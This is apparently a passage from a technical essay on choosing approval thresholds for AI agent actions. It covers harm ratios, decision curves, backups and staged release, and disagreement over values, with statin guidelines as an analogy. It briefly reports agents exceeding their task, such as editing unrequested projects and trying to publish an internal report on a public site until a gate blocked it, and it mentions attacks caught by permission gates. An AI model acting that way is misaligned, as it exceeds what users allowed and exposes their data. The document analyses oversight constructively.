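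People may also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the original label, and 67 were in a more cautious class. Many of the differences depended on whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could reverse it.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see how the classes would work as a gate. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action.

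| Policy | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs | Attacks that triggered a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the most severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about everything that changes data | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Ask by class, and keep track of whether the agent has read data | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

If one run in 1,000 were an attack and reviewers stopped every attack they saw, the class-based policy would be better than allowing everything once the harm ratio exceeded about 1,570. Neither of the other two policies would be best at any ratio. But the class-based policy caught all 11 extra attacks only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated such visits as ordinary reading, the number of attacks it caught fell back to 18.

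Anthropic grades harm in past sessions on a scale from 0 to 10 that combines size with reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file is 0, deleting rows from a production database is 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is 10. The scale is useful for ranking incidents, but it can't be used directly to set a threshold, because a harm graded 10 may be a million times as bad as one graded 1.

In *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025) adapted decision curves to outcomes with several levels of severity, using models that predict how dehydrated a patient is. They split the levels in more than one place, such as severe dehydration against everything milder, and drew a curve for each split. For each curve, they divided net benefit by its maximum and averaged it over the plausible thresholds. They then combined these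 averages using "importance weights" for the splits. Both of the newer models they tested scored higher on this measure than the World Health Organization's rules.

Suppose two gates each have one alarm for any harm, which calls in an ordinary reviewer, and another for permanent harm, which also calls in the owner of the data. Gate A achieves 70% of the maximum net benefit on the first alarm and 58% on the second. Gate B achieves 50% and 85%. In a weighted average of the two percentages, B scores higher if permanent harm gets more than about 43% of the weight.

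The harm ratios and base rates determine how much weight permanent harm gets, so a team doesn't need to settle it by discussion. If 1% of actions are harmful, the harm ratio is 20, and a false alarm costs $2, each catch is worth $40, or $400 per 1,000 actions. If 0.1% of actions do permanent harm and the harm ratio for the extra call is 1,999, catching them is worth another $3,998 per 1,000 actions. Permanent harm accounts for $3,998 of the $4,398 total, so it should get 91% of the weight, and any other share would contradict the harm ratios used to draw the curves.

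### Losses that arrive together

Expected loss treats a thousand losses of $100,000 as equal to one loss of $100 million. A company that could survive the small losses one at a time might not survive the large one.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected total loss is $100,000 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of more than five losses in a year is below 0.1%. But if all the agents share a flaw that has a 0.1% chance per year of making them all fail, the company has a 0.1% chance each year of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing. Both cases have the same expected loss and the same threshold.

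Risk aversion separates the two cases by giving extra weight to large losses. One common version values money by its logarithm, so each dollar matters more the fewer the company has left. For a company with $120 million, losing $100 million at once counts as much as $215 million of small losses, which cuts the threshold by slightly more than half. For a company with $101 million, the same loss counts as much as $466 million of small losses. As the loss approaches everything the company has, the weight grows without limit and the threshold returns to zero.

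Risk aversion raises the harm ratio, and a team that makes this adjustment should say so. It makes the threshold depend on who bears the loss. For example, customers whose records could leak have no reason to accept less protection just because the company is rich.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) distinguishes giving something up to keep options open from taking special precautions against catastrophe. It bases the special precautions partly on people's failure to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and partly on the difference between known and unknown probabilities. A team can correct for the failure to appreciate expected value by estimating the loss better, which requires no risk aversion.

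A lower threshold is also a weak defense against a flaw that all the agents share. If all 1,000 agents have the same misunderstanding, it may also lower their risk scores, and every harmful action will then pass the gate at once.

### Making the action reversible

Engineers can often reduce the loss itself, which we have so far treated as a fixed input to the gate. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a system that saves the state of a file or database before any destructive action.

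In the branch deletion example, an unwanted deletion costs $500 and a $2 review averts 80% of the loss. Suppose a one-cent backup works nine times out of ten, and restoring a branch from it costs $10 of someone's time. An unwanted deletion then costs $59 on average. The next table shows the cost of a million deletions when one in 1,000 is unwanted, using the March error rates for Anthropic's classifier.

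| Policy | Reviews and backups | Lost work and repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Full pipeline | $10,000 | $168,000 | $178,000 |
| Fast filter alone | $172,000 | $126,000 | $298,000 |
| Ask about everything | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Back up, then allow everything | $10,000 | $59,000 | $69,000 |
| Back up and use the full pipeline | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

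Without backups, the full pipeline is still the best policy. Using a backup with no gate costs less than half as much. The backup also raises the review threshold from 0.5% to 4.2%, so people see fewer prompts. The cost figures are invented, but the backup would keep its advantage even if they changed considerably.

Keeping deleted items in a trash folder for 30 days works similarly. People have a month to notice a mistake while the agent keeps working, so the team gets most of the benefit of waiting without the delay. This doesn't help with mistakes that nobody notices for a year, because the folder has been emptied by then.

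A backup has to work in the conditions where someone will need it. Waghmare and Sufi list three requirements for an exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state, permission to write it back, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. They also tested several common ways of undoing an agent's work:

- **Files.** Restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits in all eight trials that included them. A method that merged the versions kept the later edits if they were in a different paragraph, and stopped without changing anything if they were on the same line.
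- **Code repositories.** After a colleague had added a newer change, the usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's in place.
- **Databases.** Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a simple check would have reported success.
- **Browser tabs.** Reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich text editor was lost in all three.

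These were small tests on artificial files, chosen to expose weaknesses, so they don't measure how often recovery fails in practice. Still, they show that an undo command alone is a poor reason to raise a threshold. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, because reverting a file on one machine doesn't withdraw software a company has already released. *Task-State Governance* (2026) warns of a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility", and its rollback screen marks the effects it can't automatically compensate for.

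If the backups in the branch example have silently stopped working, the gate will allow deletions with a 4% risk, though it should stop them at 0.5%. A team should therefore practice restoring from its backups, and the gate should confirm that each backup succeeded before applying the higher threshold. Waghmare and Sufi's system checks this and returns an action to its original class if the backup fails. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that most of the systems it covers have no way to recover from an irreversible action taken on bad information.

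A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. This gives the gate more information and adds almost no delay. For the branch deletion, it would show that the branches are on the shared server and which of them hold work that exists nowhere else. Anthropic has added a related check to auto mode. When a command could discard unsaved code changes, the classifier's input now includes whether there are any before the command runs.

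Suppose such commands have an average risk of 0.1%, which is below a 0.5% threshold, so the gate allows them all. If a dry run shows that nine in ten would discard nothing, all the risk is in the remaining tenth, which have an average risk of 1%. The gate can then escalate those and allow the rest without changing the threshold. However, a dry run that lists branches can't show which ones the user meant.

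When a flaw could affect many people at once, releasing the change in stages is often the best protection. Suppose an agent proposes a database change for 1,000 customers. There is a 0.1% chance that the change is faulty, and a fault would cost each customer $1,000. Releasing it to everyone at once has an expected loss of $1,000. If the team first releases it to ten customers and waits a day, with an 80% chance of noticing a fault before releasing it to the rest, the expected loss falls to $208. The delay is worthwhile if it costs less than $792.

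Staged release works well here because the losses are correlated. A fault that would hurt all 1,000 customers also shows up in the first ten. If each customer's data failed for a separate reason, the first ten would reveal little about the other 990, but it would be very unlikely for all of them to fail at once.

None of these methods can take back a disclosure. *Parallax* therefore requires human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, such as sending an email. Releasing a secret to ten people first doesn't help either, since any of them could pass it on. Anthropic describes how one of its agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A hard deny rule is easy to justify here because the loss could be permanent, no backup would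 reduce it, and the refusal caused only a short delay while someone fixed the upload.

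## When people disagree about the harm ratio

Most people would accept a short delay to keep a company's files off a public website, so they have little reason to argue about that harm ratio. They disagree more about other actions. They may differ over what counts as harmful, how bad it is to miss a harmful action, or whose losses count. A team should find out which of these they disagree about before it looks for a compromise.

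### What counts as harmful

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a software practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee found that an agent had created extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a project. Both agents had stayed within their permissions. Some people would call an extra file harmful and others would just delete it. Turan's simulated reviewers disagreed in a similar way about which of the same 125 actions were safe.

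Disagreement about which actions count as harmful changes the base rate and the gate's error rates before anyone mentions a harm ratio. With Anthropic's March error rates and one harmful action in 1,000, the full pipeline is better than the fast filter alone up to a harm ratio of 778. Suppose the team also counts 2,000 extra files per million actions as harmful, and that the pipeline flags 200 of them and the filter 600. Those flags now count as catches instead of false alarms, so the harm ratio above which the filter is better falls to about 160. A team with a harm ratio of 199 would therefore switch from the pipeline to the filter.

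That would be a mistake, because the team chose 199 for lost branches. If catching an extra file is worth only two false alarms, the pipeline's total benefit equals avoiding about 162,000 false alarms per million actions, compared with 103,000 for the filter. A team that widens its definition of harm has to value the new harms separately.

### How bad a miss is, and who pays for it

People who agree that a deletion was unwanted can still disagree about how bad it was. Part of that disagreement is factual. If one colleague thinks restoring a branch takes ten minutes and another thinks it takes a day, they can restore one and time it. Any disagreement that remains once they agree on the facts is about values.

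In medicine, an unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer would usually harm the same patient, so one person can weigh both errors. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' judgments tend to differ from patients', and say that the patients' views ultimately matter more. Errors sometimes harm other people too. Where waiting lists are long, a needless referral delays treatment for someone who needs it.

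At a gate, the user answers the prompts, but the harm from a miss often falls on customers, colleagues or strangers. Suppose an unwanted branch deletion causes an average loss of $500, of which the user bears $60 and colleagues bear $440. A review costs the user $2 and averts 80% of each share. A user who counts only their own loss has a harm ratio of 23 and a threshold of 4.2%. Counting everyone's loss raises the ratio to 199 and lowers the threshold to 0.5%. If the risk of an unwanted deletion is 2%, skipping the review saves the user $1.04 on average but costs colleagues $7.04.

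A ratio that comes only from users can therefore be too low, even if they answer honestly. A security officer who writes the rules but never answers a prompt has little reason to consider the burden of interruptions, and may choose a ratio that is too high.

The team could ask users about the interruptions and customers about the leaks, but it would then need a common unit to combine the answers. Money works for lost hours, but people may not accept it as a measure of the harm from a leaked medical record.

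### The dispute over statins

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart attack and stroke. Many people who have never had a heart attack or stroke take them every day for years. In 2013, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommended them for people with a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease of at least 7.5%. *Treatment gaps and potential cardiovascular risk reduction from expanded statin use* explains that the previous US threshold was a 20% risk of coronary heart disease. The 7.5% threshold also includes the risk of stroke, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

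The *2013 ACC/AHA Blood Cholesterol Guideline* (Stone, 2014) explains how its panel weighed the benefits of statins against the risk of diabetes. A moderate dose cuts the risk of heart attack or stroke by about 30% and causes about one extra case of diabetes per 1,000 people each year. Treating 100 people with a 7.5% ten-year risk for ten years would therefore prevent about two heart attacks or strokes and cause about one case of diabetes. The panel considered this worthwhile because a heart attack or stroke is "a much greater harm to health status" than a rise in blood sugar that leads to a diabetes diagnosis. For people with a risk between 5% and 7.5%, the panel thought the trade-off was less clear but called it reasonable to offer the drug.

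Some critics disputed the probabilities. NEJM Journal Watch (2013) reported that two Harvard professors had found, in a commentary, that the guideline's risk calculator overpredicted risk by 75% to 150%. If so, a predicted risk of 7.5% meant an actual risk of between 3% and 4.3%. Someone who shared all the panel's values could still object to treating those patients.

In *Should Family Physicians Follow the New ACC/AHA Cholesterol Treatment Guideline?*, Hayward (2014) objected to the guideline mainly because of values. His own risk was 7% to 8%, and he had decided not to take a statin. It would have given him about a three in 100 chance of avoiding a heart attack over ten years, which he did not think justified starting a drug without good long-term safety data. He would have taken it if his risk were 15%. He was happy to prescribe statins earlier to patients who wanted them, and he suggested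 a gray zone, such as 7.5% to 12.5%, in which the patient's preference should decide.

Other experts chose different thresholds. In *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022), the USPSTF, an independent panel on preventive medicine, recommends prescribing statins at a 10% threshold for people who also have a risk factor such as high blood pressure. In *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention* (2020), Yebyo, Zappacosta and colleagues weighted each benefit and side effect by the preferences of people they had surveyed in Switzerland and Ethiopia, then calculated thresholds for 186 countries.

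| | Threshold for treatment | Range left to discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Stone (2013 guideline) | 7.5% | 5% to 7.5% |
| Hayward | 12.5% | 7.5% to 12.5% |
| USPSTF | 10% | 7.5% to 10% |
| Yebyo and colleagues, men | 14% to 18.5%, depending on age | none given |
| Yebyo and colleagues, women | 19% to 22%, depending on age | none given |

Facts and values both affect the last two rows. When Yebyo and colleagues took side-effect data only from randomized trials, the thresholds fell to 11–15% for men and 15–18% for women.

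In *Patient Preference Distribution for Use of Statin Therapy*, Brodney, Valentine and colleagues (2021) showed 304 US adults their own risk with and without a statin, along with the possible side effects, and asked whether they wanted the drug. Among those with a risk of at least 7.5%, 58% wanted it, rising to 75% among those with a risk of at least 20%. But 31% of people with a risk below 5% wanted it too, so no threshold came close to satisfying everyone. The sample was an online panel, and people who knew more about statins were less likely to want one.

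The 2026 US guideline has since adopted a new risk calculator. It recommends treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% and considers it reasonable from 3%, according to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. The cut is smaller than it appears, because the new calculator's estimates are 40% to 50% lower than the old one's, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026). A risk of 5% on the new calculator therefore corresponds to roughly 8% to 10% on the old one.

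The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more US adults are eligible for statins under the 2026 guideline than under the previous one. The largest increase is among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a high thirty-year risk. People with the same data can also disagree about how far ahead to count harm.

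### What software practitioners allow

Salerno and colleagues found wide differences among people who use coding agents at work. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, and 13 worked for companies with more than 500 employees. The researchers then surveyed a larger group to see whether they recognized the same patterns, recruiting respondents through industry contacts, social media and Reddit. Of the 115 people in the survey sample, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

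About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. (Some gave more than one answer.) Nearly everyone, 98%, was more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. They were more divided about riskier requests:

| Request | Less likely to allow | Would never allow |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | 69% | 23% |
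| Using administrator rights | | 56% |
| Reading email or other personal information | | 59% |
| Reading sensitive data | | 62% |

The same person may also answer differently at different times. About 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of what the agent produced.

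These percentages can't be converted into harm ratios, because the survey had no question about how many prompts it is worth answering to prevent one loss. Someone who never lets an agent delete files may think the loss would be terrible, may think agents are careless, or, like one interviewee, may prefer to do any justified deletion personally. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers, who may have stronger opinions about permissions than most users. The study covered only people who use agents, so it can't show what those people's customers would want.

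### When one gate suits everyone

People don't need to agree on a harm ratio if one gate is best across the whole disputed range, as with the range of 50 to 300 for branch deletions. Vickers and colleagues suggest labeling the horizontal axis of a decision curve "preference" because each person can find their own place on it.

Suppose three people give harm ratios of 9, 99 and 999 for the same class of action. Their thresholds are 10%, 1% and 0.1%. With Anthropic's March error rates and one harmful action in 1,000, the net benefits in catches per million actions are:

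| Harm ratio | Allow everything | Full pipeline | Fast filter alone | Ask about everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | **386** | −8,501 | −110,000 |
| 99 | 0 | **790** | 76 | −9,091 |
| 999 | 0 | 826 | **849** | 0 |

The people with ratios of 9 and 99 both prefer the full pipeline, which is best for ratios from 4.8 to 778, so they don't need to agree on a ratio even though theirs differ by a factor of 11. The person with a ratio of 999 prefers the fast filter alone.

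The table also shows how much each person would lose by their own harm ratio. The person at 999 would lose 23 catches per million actions if the team chose the pipeline, and the person at 9 would lose the equivalent of 8,887 if it chose the filter. These losses can't be subtracted from each other because they are in different units, with a catch worth 999 false alarms to the first person and 9 to the second.

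### Why no average is neutral

A team that needs a single threshold might average the three answers. The result depends on what it averages:

| What the team averages | Resulting harm ratio | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (10%, 1%, 0.1%) | 26 | 3.7% |
| Harm ratios (9, 99, 999) | 369 | 0.27% |
| Inverse ratios (1/9, 1/99, 1/999) | 24.5 | 3.9% |

The highest of these thresholds is more than 14 times the lowest, although all three come from the same answers.

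A harm ratio doesn't measure how one person's costs compare with another's, so the team has to decide what to hold equal when it combines several ratios.

Averaging the ratios assumes that a false alarm is equally bad for all three people. A catch is then worth 9, 99 or 999 false alarms, so the person at 999 dominates the result. Averaging the inverse ratios assumes that a catch is equally good for all three. The person at 9 then dominates, because they are treated as minding false alarms 111 times as much as the person at 999. Averaging the thresholds assumes that the harm of a false alarm plus the benefit of a catch is the same for all three, as a Brier curve does. When thresholds are low, this is nearly the same as averaging the inverse ratios.

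People's reasons for their answers sometimes favor one method. If the person whose ratio is 9 answers prompts while trying to fix a broken server, interruptions may bother that person more, and it makes sense to treat the benefit of a catch as equal for both people. If the person whose ratio is 999 has private records at stake, it makes more sense to treat the harm of an interruption as equal. Converting everything to dollars avoids the problem only if a dollar matters equally to everyone. How much one person's annoyance should count against another person's loss is a moral question, and collecting more data on actions and outcomes won't settle it.

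Taking the median gives 99 whether the team uses ratios or thresholds. But using the median is also a moral choice, because it ignores how strongly the people at either end feel. The median would still be 99 if the highest answer were a million.

The choice of average doesn't always matter. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, all three averages fall between 4.8 and 778, so each selects the full pipeline. When one action in 100 is harmful, the filter is the better choice above a ratio of 77. Averaging the ratios then selects the filter, while averaging the thresholds or the inverse ratios still selects the pipeline. A team should check whether the averages lead to different gates before arguing about which average is fair.

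### Weighting the curve

Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, propose a way to choose between two models when each is better over part of the range. They weight the net benefit at each threshold by how common that threshold is, then add up the results. They estimate how common each threshold is from past decisions about whether to treat and each patient's predicted risk. In one simulation, their method detected 53% of the time that one model was better, compared with 31% for the standard method.

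Net benefit always fixes the value of a catch at 1, so for a yes/no gate, weighting the curve by people's preferences is the same as averaging their inverse ratios. The result is not a neutral summary of those preferences. If the three people count equally, the pipeline scores 667 and the filter −2,525, almost entirely because of the person at 9.

Treating all thresholds in the range as equally common isn't neutral either. Quintana and colleagues call this assumption the central limitation of the unweighted version. For a range of 0.1% to 10%, it puts 91% of the weight on thresholds above 1%, which correspond to harm ratios below 99.

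Estimates of how common each threshold is would also be unreliable at a gate, because past approvals are poor evidence of a harm ratio. They also leave out people who bear the harm but never see an approval prompt.

### Separate thresholds above a common floor

When a harm falls only on the user, such as losing local files that nobody else needs, the team can let each user choose the threshold for their own agent. Patients in the gray zone of the statin debate choose for themselves in the same way, since they are the ones who take the pill and bear the risk.

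For harm to others, the team can set a floor, a minimum harm ratio that users may raise but not lower. If the floor for deleting shared branches is 199, the users at 9 and 99 move up to 199 and the user at 999 stays at 999. When one deletion in 1,000 is unwanted, the floor changes nothing for the first two users, because the pipeline is best at 9, 99 and 199. When one in 100 is unwanted, the floor moves the user at 9 from the pipeline to the filter, which adds about 80,000 false alarms per million actions. The extra reviews protect colleagues, so the company could reasonably give the user time to do them.

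Someone still has to decide who sets the floor and how. A floor also doesn't help when everyone shares one agent, such as one that answers a company's customer email.

### Following the strictest person

Another approach is to use the highest harm ratio that any affected person gives. This protects people whom a majority might ignore, and nobody has to compare harm to one person with harm to another.

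Its weakness is that the answer depends heavily on how many people are affected. If one person in 100 would accept any number of prompts to prevent a leak, there is a 95% chance that a group of 300 customers includes at least one such person. The threshold would then be zero, and if reviewers sometimes miss things, the gate would have to refuse everything. Customers who don't answer the prompts also have no reason to limit the number they would accept.

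The approach can be wasteful even with three people. Following the person whose harm ratio is 999 means using the filter, which adds 80,919 false alarms and 104 catches per million actions. If a false alarm is equally bad for everyone, that person gains the equivalent of about 23,000 avoided false alarms, and the other two lose about 151,000 between them. The comparison is even more lopsided if we instead assume that a catch is equally valuable to everyone. A veto is easier to defend for a few severe harms, where the people at risk haven't agreed to it and can't be compensated.

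### Giving the decision to an accountable body

Someone still has to set the floor or choose the average. A company could give the job to a named group that has to publish its reasons and can be challenged. The statin panels are a useful model, partly because of what went wrong. The 2013 panel stated its value judgment openly, so Hayward could say exactly where he disagreed. But according to an editor's note to Hayward's article, the American Academy of Family Physicians raised concerns about conflicts of interest among nearly half the panel's members. Brodney and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, patients' preferences for statins had not informed any of the three US thresholds they compared.

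Brodney and colleagues describe an older proposal by Eddy, a writer on guidelines, for deciding how binding a recommendation should be. It should be mandatory only if at least 95% of the people it applies to agree that the outcomes are desirable. With 60% to 95% agreement, it should be a guideline that allows exceptions. Below 60%, it should be an option. No statin threshold in the Brodney survey reached 95% agreement. The rule suits a gate when the harms fall on the user. When they fall on others, counting only users would leave the decision to the people who save time and exclude the people who bear the losses.

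The group should therefore include people whom a miss would harm as well as people who answer the prompts. Brodney and colleagues mention citizen juries as another option, in which a small group learns about the benefits and harms before stating their preferences. These juries take a lot of work and involve few people, so a company would probably reserve them for harms such as leaks of customer records. For branch deletions, a meeting between the agent's users and the colleagues who share the server may be enough. The group should record the harm ratio, whose losses it counted and which facts it relied on, so that nobody mistakes a later change in the risk score for a change in values.
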